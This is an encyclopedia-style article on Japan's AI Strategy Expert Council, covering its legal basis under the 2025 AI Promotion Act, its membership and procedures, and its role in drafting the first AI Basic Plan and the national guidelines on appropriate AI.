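# Japan's AI Strategy Expert Council (人工知能戦略専門調査会)

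## Legal basis, members and working procedure

The AI Strategy Expert Council (人工知能戦略専門調査会) is a panel of 16 outside experts that has advised the Japanese government on artificial intelligence since September 2025. It works under the AI Strategy Headquarters, which the prime minister heads and which includes every cabinet minister. The council advises ministers, who make the decisions. It discussed drafts of the first AI Basic Plan and of national guidelines on appropriate AI, both of which the government adopted in December 2025. It then discussed drafts of the second AI Basic Plan, which followed in July 2026. Its members work in universities, law firms, companies and public bodies. The Cabinet Office (内閣府) staffs the council and publishes its rosters, papers and minutes, which are the main public record of its work.

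### The AI Promotion Act

The council's work stems from the AI Promotion Act, which parliament passed on 28 May 2025 and which took full effect on 1 September. According to 内閣府's *人工知能戦略専門調査会における検討状況について* (2025), a progress note on the council's work, Japan was behind in developing and using AI, and many citizens were uneasy about the technology. The government therefore wanted a law that would both promote innovation and address risks, in addition to the criminal code and industry-specific laws.

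Under Article 13 of the Act, the state draws up guidelines, in line with international norms, on the appropriate development and use of AI. Under Article 16, it gathers information, analyses cases in which AI has harmed people's rights or interests, considers countermeasures, and gives businesses guidance and advice. Article 18 provides for the AI Basic Plan, which sets out the government's basic policy on AI and the measures it will take. Articles 19 to 28 concern the Headquarters, which can ask other government bodies for the cooperation it needs.

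The Act contains no penalties. Its four chapters, listed in Japanese Law Translation's *人工知能関連技術の研究開発及び活用の推進に関する法律* (2025), cover general provisions, basic measures, the Basic Plan and the Headquarters. Businesses must cooperate with the state's measures, but they face no fine under this law if they don't. According to the minutes in 内閣府's *人工知能戦略専門調査会（第４回）議事概要* (2026), Naoto Ikigai, a law professor on the Expert Council, described Article 16 in April 2026 as a voluntary framework for collecting information and saw a problem in making the guidance and advice effective as AI turns into social infrastructure. Because the Act compels so little, much depends on the wording of the plan and the guidelines, which the council comments on.

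### How the government set up the council

The Expert Council's legal basis is a decision that the Headquarters took on 12 September 2025 under Article 1 of a cabinet order on the Headquarters (No. 281 of 2025), which is itself subordinate to the Act. The draft of the decision, 内閣府's *人工知能戦略専門調査会の設置について（案）* (2025), gives the council the task of investigating specialised matters, including the Article 13 guidelines, the investigations and research under Article 16, and the Basic Plan. The prime minister appoints the members from among people with academic knowledge or practical experience of AI-related technology, and the members elect their own chair. They may call in outside witnesses and set up working groups. The Cabinet Office's science, technology and innovation secretariat (the Secretariat) handles the administration, and the chair decides any other matters concerning how the council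 runs.

The decision does not set the number of members or reserve seats for particular interests. It also does not require the Headquarters to follow the council's advice or to give reasons for departing from it. According to the minutes in 内閣府's *人工知能戦略本部（第１回）議事概要* (2025), ministers adopted the decision as drafted, in a 20-minute meeting that also covered the Basic Plan and the guidelines.

On the same day, the Headquarters created another body with a very similar name, the AI Strategy Promotion Council (人工知能戦略推進会議), to get ministries to work together on AI. It has no outside experts. The minister for AI strategy chairs it, and the founding decision, 内閣府's *人工知能戦略推進会議の開催について* (2025), lists 39 ordinary members, all officials, from bodies including the National Security Secretariat, the police, the Imperial Household Agency and the Casino Regulatory Commission. According to draft rules in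 内閣府's *人工知能戦略推進会議の運営について（案）* (2025), the Promotion Council also meets in private, and a paper can stay unpublished if whoever submitted it does not consent to its release.

### The members

The Cabinet Office's *人工知能戦略専門調査会 委員名簿* (member roster) lists the following names and posts as of September 2025. The last column marks members who had sat on the AI Strategy Council (AI戦略会議), the expert meeting that had advised the government since May 2023.

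| Member | Affiliation | Background | On the earlier AI Strategy Council |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yutaka Matsuo (chair) | Professor, Graduate School of Engineering, University of Tokyo | Academic | Yes (chair) |
| Naoto Ikigai | Professor, Graduate School of Law, Hitotsubashi University | Academic | No |
| Arisa Ema | Associate professor, Tokyo College, University of Tokyo | Academic | Yes |
| Yoshihiro Kawahara | Professor, Graduate School of Engineering, University of Tokyo | Academic | Yes |
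| Shinichi Yamaguchi | Associate professor, Center for Global Communications, International University of Japan | Academic | Yes |
| Atsushi Okada | Partner, Mori Hamada & Matsumoto | Lawyer | Yes |
| Shinnosuke Fukuoka | Partner, Nishimura & Asahi | Lawyer | No |
| Ren Ito | Co-founder and chief operating officer, Sakana AI | Company | No |
| Yosuke Okada | Chief executive, ABEJA | Company | No |
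| Hiroaki Kitano | Chief technology fellow, Sony Group | Company | Yes |
| Yohei Sadoshima | President, Cork | Company | Yes |
| Kunihiro Tanaka | President, Sakura Internet | Company | Yes |
| Miho Naganuma | Senior professional, CDO Office, NEC | Company | No |
| Masaya Mori | Chief AI officer, Hakuhodo DY Holdings | Company | No |
| Yuko Harayama | Head, Tokyo expert support centre of the Global Partnership on AI | International body | No |
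| Akiko Murakami | Director, AI Safety Institute (AISI) | Public body | No |

The members are five academics, two lawyers, seven people from companies and two heads of public or international bodies. Several of the companies have a direct stake in AI policy. Sakana AI and ABEJA develop AI, Sakura Internet runs data centres, and NEC sells AI systems to businesses and government. The council's advice on the guidelines therefore comes partly from firms that will have to apply them. Murakami has a similar stake because she directs an institute whose powers and budget the council regularly discusses. No member works for a foreign AI developer.

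All eight members of the earlier AI Strategy Council, including Matsuo, joined the expert council, where they fill half the seats. At least three other members, Murakami, Ikigai and Naganuma, came from the AI Institutional Study Group (AI制度研究会), which had worked on the legal framework before the Act. Matsuo had also chaired that group, with Murakami as deputy. Many of the people who advise on carrying out the Act therefore helped prepare it, so they need little introduction to the subject but are also less likely to question the Act's basic design.

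Nobody on the Expert Council's roster comes from a consumer organisation, a trade union or a patients' or citizens' group. 内閣府's *AI戦略会議（第12回）・AI制度研究会（第6回）合同会議 議事要旨* (2024), the minutes of a joint meeting of the two earlier bodies, lists Yuka Kakinuma among the study group's members. She came from the national association of consumer counsellors, who take complaints at local consumer centres. The study group also had officers of two trade associations, one for deep learning and one for software, and the Expert Council no longer has those seats. An official of the Consumer Affairs Agency observed the second, third and sixth meetings, but an agency official speaks for the government. Some members do raise the public's worries, Harayama about children and Ema about people in weak social positions, but they do so as scholars and specialists rather than as representatives of a consumer organisation.

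The membership appears stable, as no new names appear in the minutes up to June 2026. Yamaguchi had become a full professor by April 2026, and Naganuma had moved to another division of NEC by June. Atsushi Okada, Tanaka, Harayama and Murakami missed the June meeting but had attended in April.

### From draft to decision

At the first meeting, on 19 September 2025, the members elected Matsuo chair and approved the operating rules (内閣府, *人工知能戦略専門調査会運営規則*, 2025). Under these rules, the chair convenes and presides over meetings, and members may attend online. In especially urgent cases, the chair can have the council deliberate in writing. The articles on meetings set no quorum or voting procedure.

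A round of discussion begins with a paper from the Secretariat's AI policy office. The first was a rough outline of the Basic Plan that predated the council. Minoru Kiuchi, then minister for AI strategy, showed it to the Headquarters on 12 September, and Prime Minister Shigeru Ishiba named the plan's four pillars at the same meeting. The experts received the outline for comment a week later. When the plan came up for revision, discussion again began with a Secretariat paper, 内閣府's *人工知能基本計画の改定に向けて* (2026), a set of slides labelled a basis for discussion.

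Members then speak one after another. The first meeting had 16 members and lasted 100 minutes, so each had at most about six minutes, even before subtracting time for the minister's speeches and the ministries' remarks. The minister, Kiuchi, had to leave partway through. The order of speakers in 内閣府's *人工知能戦略専門調査会（第１回）議事概要* (2025) indicates that he had heard six members by then, four of them from companies. Both lawyers, and every academic except Kawahara, spoke after he left. The minutes show hardly any exchange between members, but they summarize the "main opinions" by speaker and could have omitted a real argument.

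Officials attend throughout. At the second meeting, 34 of them observed, more than twice the number of experts, and eight ministries and offices presented their own AI measures before any expert commented on the outline. Ministries also answer members' points at the end. In 内閣府's *人工知能戦略専門調査会（第２回）議事概要* (2025), the Secretariat's Tetsuro Fukunaga promised to consider changing the outline in light of the comments and to put concrete measures in the full text. Matsuo concluded that members broadly agreed on the direction. The closest the council came to a vote was when Matsuo asked each member about a proposal for six working groups, and nobody objected.

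The last step is the hardest to follow from outside. 内閣府's *人工知能戦略専門調査会（第３回） 議事概要* (2025) records that on 5 December 2025 the council left the final handling of both the plan and the guidelines to the chair. The full text of the guidelines was open for public comment from that day until 11 December. Fukunaga said that discussion would continue based on the results, but the council did not hold its fourth meeting until April. The Headquarters approved both documents as drafted on 19 December, in ten minutes according to the times in 内閣府's *人工知能戦略本部（第３回） 議事概要* (2025), and the Cabinet adopted the plan four days later. The council's minutes do not record any changes between 5 and 19 December, so a reader has to compare the drafts to find them. The council did the same in June 2026, leaving the second plan and a strategy for vertical AI (AI built for one industry or public service) to Matsuo.

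The council meets in private. After each meeting the chair prepares a summary, which attendees check. The Cabinet Office normally publishes the summary and the meeting papers, but the chair may withhold all or part of either. There is no published transcript, so the exact words and tone are lost, but the summaries attribute each opinion to a named member, so readers can trace a suggestion from one person into a later draft.

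The AI Strategy Council had worked differently. Its meeting of 2 June 2025 lasted half an hour at the prime minister's office, with Ishiba present, according to 内閣府's *第14回 ＡＩ戦略会議 議事要旨* (2025). Five of its eight members attended, and one of the papers, a draft section of the government's innovation strategy, was not published. The Expert Council meets for up to two hours at a time, and the minister for AI strategy attends, but the prime minister does not appear in any of its published attendance lists.

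### Meetings, September 2025 to June 2026

| Meeting | Date and time | Agenda | Members present |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1st | 19 September 2025, 16:30–18:10 | Election of the chair; operating rules; rough outline of the first Basic Plan; preparation of the guidelines | 16 of 16 |
| 2nd | 4 November 2025, 17:30–19:30 | Outlines of the plan and the guidelines; creation of six working groups | 16 of 16 |
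| 3rd | 5 December 2025, 16:30–18:30 | Drafts of the plan and the guidelines after public comment on the outlines | 11 of 16 |
| 4th | 9 April 2026, 16:00–18:00 | Revision of the Basic Plan | 14 of 16, plus written comments from Naganuma |
| 5th | Between the 4th and 6th meetings; exact date unknown | Unknown | Unknown |
| 6th | 26 June 2026, 16:00–18:00 | Draft of the second Basic Plan after public comment; draft strategy for vertical AI; a new working group on AI rules | 12 of 16 |

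The fifth meeting is known only from the numbering. It probably dealt with the draft of the second plan, since the government released that draft for public comment on 19 June, a week before the sixth meeting, which is recorded in 内閣府's *人工知能戦略専門調査会（第６回） 議事概要* (2026).

Seven members attended all five of the other meetings: Matsuo, Ikigai, Kawahara, Fukuoka, Ito, Mori and Yosuke Okada. Turnout was lowest on 5 December 2025, when the council could last comment on the first plan and the guidelines before handing them to the chair. Ema, Harayama, Yamaguchi, Sadoshima and Tanaka were absent. In September, Harayama had asked for early action to protect teenagers from emotional harm, and Ema had asked for attention to bias and human dignity. Yamaguchi had asked for a response to deepfakes, and Sadoshima had conveyed creators' worries about copyright. Absent members can send written comments, as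 Naganuma did in April 2026, but the December minutes mention none.

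## The first AI Basic Plan, September to December 2025

The Secretariat wrote five versions of the first AI Basic Plan between September and December 2025. Ministers saw the first, an 11-page rough outline, on 12 September, and 内閣府 gave the council the same text on 19 September. The outline already had the four chapters, three principles and four policies of the final plan. Officials had settled this structure before the council first met, though the experts could still argue about wording and individual measures.

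### From outline to cabinet decision

The September outline consisted of short notes, many without verbs. The Secretariat expanded it for the council's meeting on 4 November, and 内閣府's new version listed the responsible ministries next to each measure. By then Japan had a new prime minister, Sanae Takaichi, and a new minister for AI strategy, Kimi Onoda. The next outline, which 内閣府 prepared for the Headquarters after the council's meeting, described AI strategy as the core of "crisis-management investment" and "growth investment", two of the Takaichi government's slogans. It also included several points that experts had raised on 4 November.

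The public could comment on the outline from 21 to 27 November. The Cabinet Office (内閣府) counted 603 comments, 171 from organisations and 432 from individuals. Some praised the aim of balancing innovation and risk. Others wanted the government to make sure that people "trying out AI" would not infringe copyright, or to train local officials in ageing regions first so that they could teach residents. In its general reply, the Cabinet Office promised only to use the comments as a reference for the plan and later policy.

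The Japan Newspaper Publishers and Editors Association said it was extremely regrettable that the public had less than a week to comment, and doubted that the government meant to respect public opinion. It also said the basic policies leaned too far towards using and developing AI, and wanted them to include risks and intellectual property. The Japan Association of New Economy, a business group headed by Hiroshi Mikitani, said instead that the draft lacked a sense of crisis. It suggested adding a warning that Japan had lost the competition in cloud computing and would probably lose in AI too.

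The later drafts moved closer to the business group's views. The four basic policies kept their emphasis and still do not mention intellectual property, which appears only in the list of risks and the detailed measures. In November, the passage on Japan's position described AI investment as small for the size of the economy. The adopted version is harsher, stating that Japan trails even some countries with smaller economies and falls further behind every year. Jiji Press' *Japan Govt Adopts 1st Basic Plan on AI* (2025) highlighted that warning. The plan omits the business group's remark about cloud computing.

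By 5 December, eight days after comments closed, the Secretariat had a full 15-page draft. According to the Cabinet Office's minutes of that day's council meeting, Murakami noted strong public concern about rights and safety, and Kitano saw an aversion to risk and said it called for careful explanation. The Secretariat announced a second round of comments on the guidelines but not on the plan.

The plan changed again after the council left it to Matsuo. The version ministers approved on 19 December, as it appears in 内閣府's papers for that meeting, has several passages that 内閣府's 5 December draft lacks. The additions include a subtitle about Japan's revival through "trustworthy AI", a commitment to set benchmarks, an immediate increase in AISI's staff to about double, and a mechanism to get senior officials to use generative AI themselves.

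According to the Cabinet Office's minutes, Takaichi attached seven instructions to the decision. More than 100,000 government employees were to have access to Gennai, the government's own AI platform, from May 2026, and the state would put more than one trillion yen into AI measures for the time being. She also told Onoda to produce a fuller version of the plan by the summer. The Cabinet adopted the first plan on 23 December, after she had given these instructions.

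### What the plan contains

*Artificial Intelligence Basic Plan* (Cabinet Office of Japan, 2025), the government's provisional English translation, gives the overall aim as becoming "the most AI-friendly country in the world". The Japanese slogan is more specific and refers to the country where AI is easiest to develop and use. Chapter 1 explains this aim, Chapter 2 the principles and policies, and Chapter 3 the measures. Chapter 4 covers follow-up and revision, which the government intends to do every year for now.

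The plan starts from the observation that Japanese people and companies use little AI. Because basic research and practical application are closely linked in AI, low use also holds back development. Wider use generates data and exposes problems, both of which help developers build better systems. But people will only use AI if they trust it, so the government treats risk management as a condition for growth. Three principles follow: promoting innovation while mitigating risks, responding quickly to change, and integrating domestic and foreign AI policy.

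The first of the four policies is to use AI. The government wants to start in its own offices and help local authorities and small companies do the same. It also plans to promote AI in fields such as medicine, care, farming, construction, policing and defence. Ministries are to put government data into machine-readable form and build a platform for sharing data between organisations. The Personal Information Protection Commission is to prepare an amendment to the privacy law that would settle when AI development counts as producing statistics and what consent it needs in those cases.

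Under the second policy, creating AI, the government backs physical AI (AI that moves robots, vehicles and other machines), partly by having public bodies buy AI robots. It also supports AI for scientific research and drug discovery, Japanese-language data, and models that reflect Japanese culture and customs. The infrastructure measures cover data centres, chips, power and communications networks, and a successor to the supercomputer Fugaku.

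The third policy is to make AI trustworthy. It covers the guidelines under Article 13, studies of harms such as deepfakes under Article 16, a stronger AISI, and technology for recognising AI-generated content. Abroad, Japan wants to keep promoting the Hiroshima AI Process, help write technical standards and take part in talks on military AI.

The fourth policy concerns working alongside AI. Ministries are to study which jobs AI replaces and which it complements, support retraining, and consider who is liable when AI causes damage. They will also look into an "AI economic sphere" in which AI agents trade with one another. Schools and universities are to strengthen "human capabilities" such as creativity, judgement and communication.

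In November, Atsushi Okada asked for clear timelines and clear responsibility, with or without numerical targets. The plan names the ministries responsible for each measure, but it sets hardly any deadlines and has no budget.

### The dispute over numerical targets

The Secretariat's head had promised at the first meeting to work on numerical targets, and the council argued about them on 4 November. According to Cabinet Office (内閣府) minutes, a Secretariat official told the government's science advisers on 20 November that the share of individuals in Japan using AI had risen from 9% in 2023 to 27% in 2024, compared with 70 to 80% in the United States and China. Japan had meanwhile fallen from 12th to 14th place in private AI investment.

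Mori wanted quantitative targets for AI use in every age group. His example of a useful target was to make 90% of working documents readable by AI within two years. Ikegai, the law professor, wanted numbers for safety as well, and proposed measuring AISI's budget and staff against those of its counterparts in the United States and Europe. Yamaguchi and Naganuma also favoured targets. Yamaguchi added that the government would need a way to analyse why it missed any of them.

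According to the Cabinet Office (内閣府) minutes, Ema objected that a simple usage target turns use into the goal, so that organisations adopt AI for form's sake. She preferred to count published examples of practical use, which others could copy. Atsushi Okada shared her worry and added that officials might put resources into whatever they count and neglect what they cannot count, and that numbers can quickly go out of date in such a fast-moving field. Fukuoka proposed indicators instead. He argued that people look for someone to blame when officials miss a fixed target, whereas a poor result on an indicator should lead them to review the policy or the indicator itself. He still wanted the plan to state sums and periods for AI investment.

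Nearly everyone in the two camps wanted officials to measure something, but they disagreed on whether published numbers should be used to push reluctant organisations to act or only to show the government whether its policy works. The Secretariat official told the science advisers that there had been more worries about numbers becoming ends in themselves than calls for specific indicators. The minutes of 4 November do not clearly support this. Six members favoured numerical targets in some form (Mori, Ikegai, Yamaguchi, Naganuma, Yosuke Okada and Harayama), while Ema, Atsushi Okada, Fukuoka and Murakami mainly urged caution. However, several of the six attached conditions, so the count depends on how one reads them.

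On 5 December, Fukuoka advised against forcing numbers into the plan before anyone had studied them properly. He suggested comparing Japan with Britain, Germany, France and South Korea, because he found a comparison with the United States or China unrealistic. Kawahara wanted a permanent expert organisation inside government to do the monitoring. Murakami opposed setting up any new organisation while skilled people were scarce, and preferred closer cooperation between existing ones. Matsuo also warned against haste.

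The adopted plan sets no target for the share of citizens, companies or officials who use AI, and leaves the Headquarters to set and monitor "appropriate benchmarks". The government also aims to create conditions in which all central government employees can feel that the quality of their work has improved, which would be hard to verify. Ikegai did better than Mori, because the plan does make one staffing commitment, an increase at AISI, with the British institute's staff of about 200 as the yardstick. The dispute was only postponed, since Takaichi's order for a fuller plan included investment targets.

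### Which models Japan should build

Members also disagreed, less openly, about what kind of AI models Japan should build. Much of the debate was about foundation models, the large general-purpose systems that developers adapt to particular tasks. In September, Ito argued for using several models side by side and combining them to suit the application. He said that relying on a single model was a risk to economic security, and that building a foundation model no longer always took hundreds of billions of yen. In November he added that developers could now make new models out of existing ones, which gives smaller developers a chance. Ito had a commercial interest in the question through Sakana AI, but others reached similar conclusions from different starting points.

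Sadoshima, who runs a company in the creative industries, thought the United States and China led in giant models and Japan could compete with small ones for particular industries and cultural fields. Harayama wanted investment in small language models for diversity. Kawahara and Fukuoka emphasised openness more, according to the Cabinet Office (内閣府) minutes of the September meeting. Kawahara wanted Japan to develop good models and release them, and Fukuoka suggested publishing Japanese-language models as open source and adding data from elsewhere in Asia so that neighbouring countries would use them too.

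Openness is the only one of these ideas that clearly became more prominent in the drafts. The September outline referred generally to "open" AI models. The December draft named open-source models and open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download. Ito and Kitano both supported such models on 5 December, when the draft already named them. Ito saw public funding as a reason to publish the results, and open models as a form of Japanese soft power in developing countries. Kitano thought it unrealistic to expect Japan to suddenly produce a technology giant, and saw more promise in building open models with other countries.

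The plan does not adopt Ito's idea of having several models as insurance, and it does not mention small models by name. It includes energy-efficient models, but also higher performance and models that handle images and sound as well as text. The government allowed for most approaches and did not say which would get the money.

### Five requests compared with the text

The table compares five requests from members with the successive versions of the plan. The first November column covers the outline before the council on 4 November, and the second covers the revision that followed.

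| Request | September outline | Outline of 4 November | Revised November outline | Adopted plan |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Add "trustworthy" to the slogan (Ema, September) | Slogan alone | Slogan alone | Pursuit of "trustworthy AI" placed before the slogan | Same, and "trustworthy AI" in the subtitle |
| Drop "counter-offensive" (Ema and Harayama, November) | Phrase present | Phrase present | Phrase kept, with "together with the world" added | Phrase kept, with a more urgent heading |
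| Name world models (Fukuoka, September) | Absent | Absent | Absent | Absent |
| Add agriculture to the fields for the counter-offensive (Harayama, November) | No fields named | Industry, medicine, research | Same three; agriculture added to another list | Same three; the other list has agriculture, forestry and fisheries |
| List dependence, emotional manipulation and mental effects as risks (Harayama, November) | Absent | Absent | "Excessive dependence" only | "Excessive dependence" only |

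The word Ema wanted, "trustworthy", appeared next to the slogan rather than in it. Her influence is hard to establish, because the September outline had already listed "trustworthy AI" as a strength that Japan should develop, and Onoda had opened the November meeting with the same theme. The government had its own reasons to make the term more prominent.

Ema and Harayama objected to the phrase "反転攻勢", literally "counter-offensive". Ema feared that foreign readers would misunderstand it. Harayama thought it made Japan look as if it were trying to catch up, when countries in the Global South were studying Japan as a model. But the phrase had strong supporters. Matsuo, Mori and Yosuke Okada had all used it in September, and Onoda used it minutes before Ema and Harayama objected. The added words "together with the world" soften it a little and may have been a response to Ema. In December, however,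 the heading changed from an "opportunity" for a counter-offensive to "now is the time" for one, and Takaichi repeated the phrase when she announced the plan. The English translation uses "strategic offensive", which no longer suggests that Japan is coming from behind but sounds just as military.

Fukuoka wanted the plan to mention world models, which predict how a physical environment will change and which he considered important for physical AI. None of the five versions mentions them, though the passages on physical AI grew longer and added self-driving vehicles and factory management.

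Agriculture had been among the fields for AI use since September, but Harayama also wanted it in the passage on the counter-offensive, because she saw a chance for Japan to lead in a sector that matters greatly to the Global South. The Secretariat left that passage unchanged and instead added agriculture to a list of industries in which Japan should seek new business models with AI.

The addition of dependence to the plan's list of risks is the change most likely to have come from the council. Harayama raised dependence in September without result, then asked for it by name on 4 November, and it appeared in the next revision. The timing does not prove that the council caused the change, because ministries were also commenting on the drafts and the Secretariat did not publish its reasons for individual changes. The revised list left out emotional manipulation and mental effects, although Kitano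 had also spoken on 4 November about the psychological effect on young people when an AI they talk to every day suddenly refuses to answer. The English translation also omits concerns about jobs and the economy that appear in the Japanese text.

By November the outline included Ema's appeal for individual dignity, and the December draft included Yosuke Okada's call for liberal arts education. Mori had urged that senior officials learn to use AI themselves, and the mechanism added after the last meeting roughly provides for this. Fukuoka had asked for concrete partnerships with Southeast Asia, India and Africa to replace vague wording on international cooperation. The revised outline named ASEAN, the association of Southeast Asian countries, but not the programmes with India or Africa. The plan left out Ikegai's proposal to use the National Diet Library as a data source, even though Onoda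 had singled it out in her closing remarks.

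## The guidelines on appropriate AI

The council discussed the guidelines alongside the first plan. The plan covers what the government will do about AI, while the guidelines cover how everyone in Japan, from companies to private citizens, should develop and use it. After ministers adopted both, the government published a provisional English translation of the guidelines, the Artificial Intelligence Strategic Headquarters' *Guideline for Ensuring the Appropriateness of Research & Development and Utilization* (2025).

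### What each group should do

The guidelines' stated purpose is to encourage "voluntary and proactive efforts". They set no single definition or standard of appropriate AI, and organisations and individuals choose their own measures according to their size and role, the risks of the AI and the technology available at the time. They should consider ten things: human-centricity, fairness, safety, transparency, accountability, security, privacy, fair competition, AI literacy and innovation. Some of these are specific. Under fair competition, a company that controls a large share of AI resources should not exploit that position to collect data unfairly. Others leave organisations a lot of discretion. For example, they are expected to provide transparency only where it is "necessary and technically feasible".

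Businesses, including foreign ones, have the most to do. They should set up a process, involving senior management, for finding and handling risks throughout the life of an AI system. They should explain within reasonable limits where training data comes from, and tell users about the system's limitations and prohibited uses. They should guard against criminal misuse, false output and bias. They should also try to develop ways of marking AI-generated content, such as digital watermarks, but need to build these in only "as necessary". Operators and service providers should plan how to keep services running after a failure. Developers and providers should stay in contact with the owners of data. The same responsibilities apply to research bodies when they supply AI to others, with some allowance for academic freedom at universities.

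The chapter does not make entirely clear which businesses it covers. It is worded for firms that develop or provide AI products and services, and one commenter warned that firms using AI only in their own work would think they did not need to act. The Cabinet Office (内閣府) replied that such firms are included, because a footnote refers to the Act's broader definition, but it left the wording unchanged.

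Central government should use AI itself, improve public understanding of it, and clarify who is responsible when something goes wrong. Every ministry must appoint an official in charge of AI governance. Local authorities have similar tasks but can adapt them to local circumstances. Citizens should obey the law, try to learn how AI works, check where its answers come from and make their own decisions. They should not use AI for slander, unfair discrimination or disinformation.

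### Legal force and related rules

The guidelines are not binding and, like the Act, carry no penalties. According to the law firm newsletter *日本のAI法制* (One Asia Lawyers, 2026), only Article 7 of the Act's 28 articles is in effect directed at companies. The firm still warns clients not to assume they need do nothing, since the guidelines and similar documents serve as practical standards of conduct. In reply to a request for stricter enforcement, 内閣府 wrote that existing laws remain the main response to AI risks and ministries would look into new risks and malicious cases as they arise.

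The government relies on ministries and trade bodies to publicize the guidelines. In March 2026, for example, the health ministry sent them to the Japan Hospital Association and asked it to inform its members.

Much of the guidelines' content comes from international documents. In September 2025, the Cabinet Office (内閣府) planned to draw on the Hiroshima AI Process and the OECD's AI principles, and to extend the scope from developers and providers to ordinary users. The adopted text refers businesses to the Hiroshima code of conduct and to ISO/IEC 42001, a standard for managing AI within an organisation. It also recommends the Hiroshima reporting framework, under which developers publish answers about how they follow the code. 24 organisations had published answers by December 2025.

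The new guidelines are more loosely tied to the AI Guidelines for Business, which the economy and communications ministries publish jointly. The business guidelines are more detailed and distinguish between developers, providers and users of AI. The September plan was for everyone to read the two sets together. When a commenter asked for a sentence explaining how they fit together, the Cabinet Office pointed to a passage under which other guidelines should be brought into line with the new ones. The adopted text does not name the AI Guidelines for Business, and the work of aligning them fell to the ministries. According to 総務省's *ＡＩネットワーク社会推進会議 ＡＩガバナンス検討会（第28回）議事概要* (2025), the chair of a communications ministry study group said on 2 December that the business guidelines would have to be consistent with the Article 13 guidelines. The ministries published a new version of the business guidelines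 on 31 March 2026.

### From rough outline to adopted text

The council saw a rough outline on 4 November. The Headquarters then approved a revised outline, which the Cabinet Office opened for comment on 21 November together with the outline of the plan. The office received 352 comments on the guidelines, 54 from organisations and 298 from individuals, mainly about false information and intellectual property. Several people mentioned fake pictures of bears. One said that a town's official account had warned residents about a bear after someone posted an AI-generated image, and feared that people would hesitate when a real bear appeared. Many commenters wanted compulsory labels and penalties.

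The second comment period, on the full draft of 5 December, was equally short. The Cabinet Office (内閣府) limited each comment to 400 characters. It received 377, 69 of them from organisations. The table shows how some of the main passages changed.

| Subject | Outline of 21 November | Draft of 5 December | Adopted text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human control | People make the decisions when using AI | People have the final say on where and under what conditions to use AI | Same |
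| Marking AI-generated content | Absent | Businesses try to develop watermarks and similar tools, and add them where necessary | Same, with provenance tracking (records of a file's origin) as another example |
| Requests to see training data | No specific provision | Businesses judge whether disclosure is necessary and respond appropriately | Businesses respond as far as possible, and at least discuss requests involving trade secrets |
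| Sharing benefits with data owners | Businesses try to find ways to do so | Only businesses with a large social impact try to do so; others stay in contact with data owners | Nearly the same |
| What citizens should understand about AI output | Source, accuracy and how the AI generated it | Source and accuracy | Same |

In its published replies, the Cabinet Office linked several of these changes directly to public comments. The passage on human control changed after a commenter objected that people would become a bottleneck if they had to make every decision. Officials dropped the generation process from the citizens' chapter because they did not want to suggest that ordinary users needed technical knowledge. The public's influence is easier to trace here than the council's, because the Cabinet Office answered representative comments one by one but did not do the same for council members'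 remarks.

The demand for compulsory labels failed in both rounds. After an earthquake off Aomori on 8 December, a commenter cited news reports that one AI-generated fake had more than 20,000 plays on TikTok, and asked for labels that even elderly people could recognise at a glance. The Cabinet Office replied that businesses should act first and that it would keep studying the problem.

The Japan Association of New Economy (新経済連盟), a business group that had also commented on the first plan, supported the voluntary approach but argued that it required cooperation with industry. In its submission of 11 December, the association said a week was too short to gather companies' views and asked for about a month. It also wanted the government to show how the outline had become the draft, and complained that one footnote only referred to a list the Cabinet Office had not yet put online. Another commenter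 thought short deadlines could skew the results, since individual rights holders can write quickly while AI companies need internal approval. The Cabinet Office said it had held two rounds because it wanted to finish by the end of the year. The association repeated its complaint about the deadline in June 2026, when it had less than a week to comment on the second plan.

### What became of the members' criticisms

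On 4 November, Atsushi Okada compared the rough outline with the AI Guidelines for Business and found unexplained differences. According to the Cabinet Office's minutes, he questioned why the outline grouped fairness with safety, why it defined transparency and accountability so vaguely, and why returns to owners of intellectual property were its only pillar of innovation. He also thought it focused too much on developers, although providers and users had responsibilities too.

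Most of the first group of problems disappeared quickly. 内閣府's summary of the rough outline combines fairness with safety and transparency with accountability, but its summary for the Headquarters later that month lists all four separately. The adopted text defines accountability in a footnote, and innovation now covers sustainability, social problems and obstacles to using AI. Okada had less success with the division of roles, as developers and providers still share almost the same list apart from the item on service continuity. The Japan Association of New Economy made a related request in December for lighter expectations of providers, because many are small firms with limited control over the AI they offer.

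Yamaguchi worried that the chapter for citizens read like an order and that people would take it for a legal duty. Its heading then became firmer, changing from matters citizens should "give consideration to" (配慮すべき) in the rough outline to matters they should "work on" (取り組むべき) in the next version. The headings for businesses and government changed in the same way, so officials were probably making the wording uniform. The chapter is fairly mild in saying that citizens should "strive" to understand AI, but blunt in telling them to obey the law and avoid misuse. The English translation repeats "shall" and sounds even more like a statute. However, the chapter was moved from third place to last, behind the one for government.

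Naganuma wanted simple guidelines that matched international rules, because extra Japanese duties would raise costs for companies operating abroad. The references to the Hiroshima documents and ISO standards largely meet this request, and she welcomed the Hiroshima elements in December. The footnote on training data is harder to reconcile with her request. Under it, businesses should display the websites or other sources behind an AI's output and respond to requests for training data. One commenter knew of no Japanese law or international agreement that required this and asked for the legal basis. The Cabinet Office rewrote the footnote but did not give a legal basis. Companies therefore face an additional expectation in Japan, though not a legal duty.

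Ikegai wanted more specific guidance and progress reports for developers of large models and for AI with a major effect on people's lives, and suggested using the Hiroshima code for advanced developers. The adopted text cites the code but does not turn it into specific commitments. It singles out businesses with a large social impact only once, in the passage on sharing benefits with data owners, where they need only "endeavour" to consider and carry out measures.

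### The argument over compliance

Ikegai also asked how to tell whether businesses were following the guidelines. In December, according to Cabinet Office (内閣府) minutes, he called for continuous monitoring, regular talks with the most influential companies, and links to government procurement and to investigations under Article 16. Procurement could give companies that want government contracts a reason to follow the voluntary rules even without penalties.

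Naganuma expected arguments about what level of effort counts as appropriate, and thought companies would need some benefit from showing that they had reached it. She wanted a system that gave companies credit for "white" information, about voluntary transparency and risk reduction, as distinct from "black" information about accidents and scandals. In November, Ema had suggested rewarding well-governed companies in a similar way to ESG investment, which takes environmental and social performance into account. Fukuoka had proposed regular published surveys of things like audits, ethics training and users' trust.

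Murakami wanted to strengthen the guidelines first, as soft law, while considering legal reform in parallel. She warned that voluntary rules would remain empty theory without concrete measures and monitoring, so her position was closer to Ikegai's than "soft law first" suggests. The council took up changes to the Act itself in 2026.

The question Naganuma raised complicates both monitoring and rewards. Without a common standard, it would be hard for inspectors to say who complies and for companies to prove that they do. Some commenters drew the opposite conclusion from Naganuma's. One argued that working out how much governance was enough had itself become a burden that held back innovation, and asked for a law with minimum duties and penalties.

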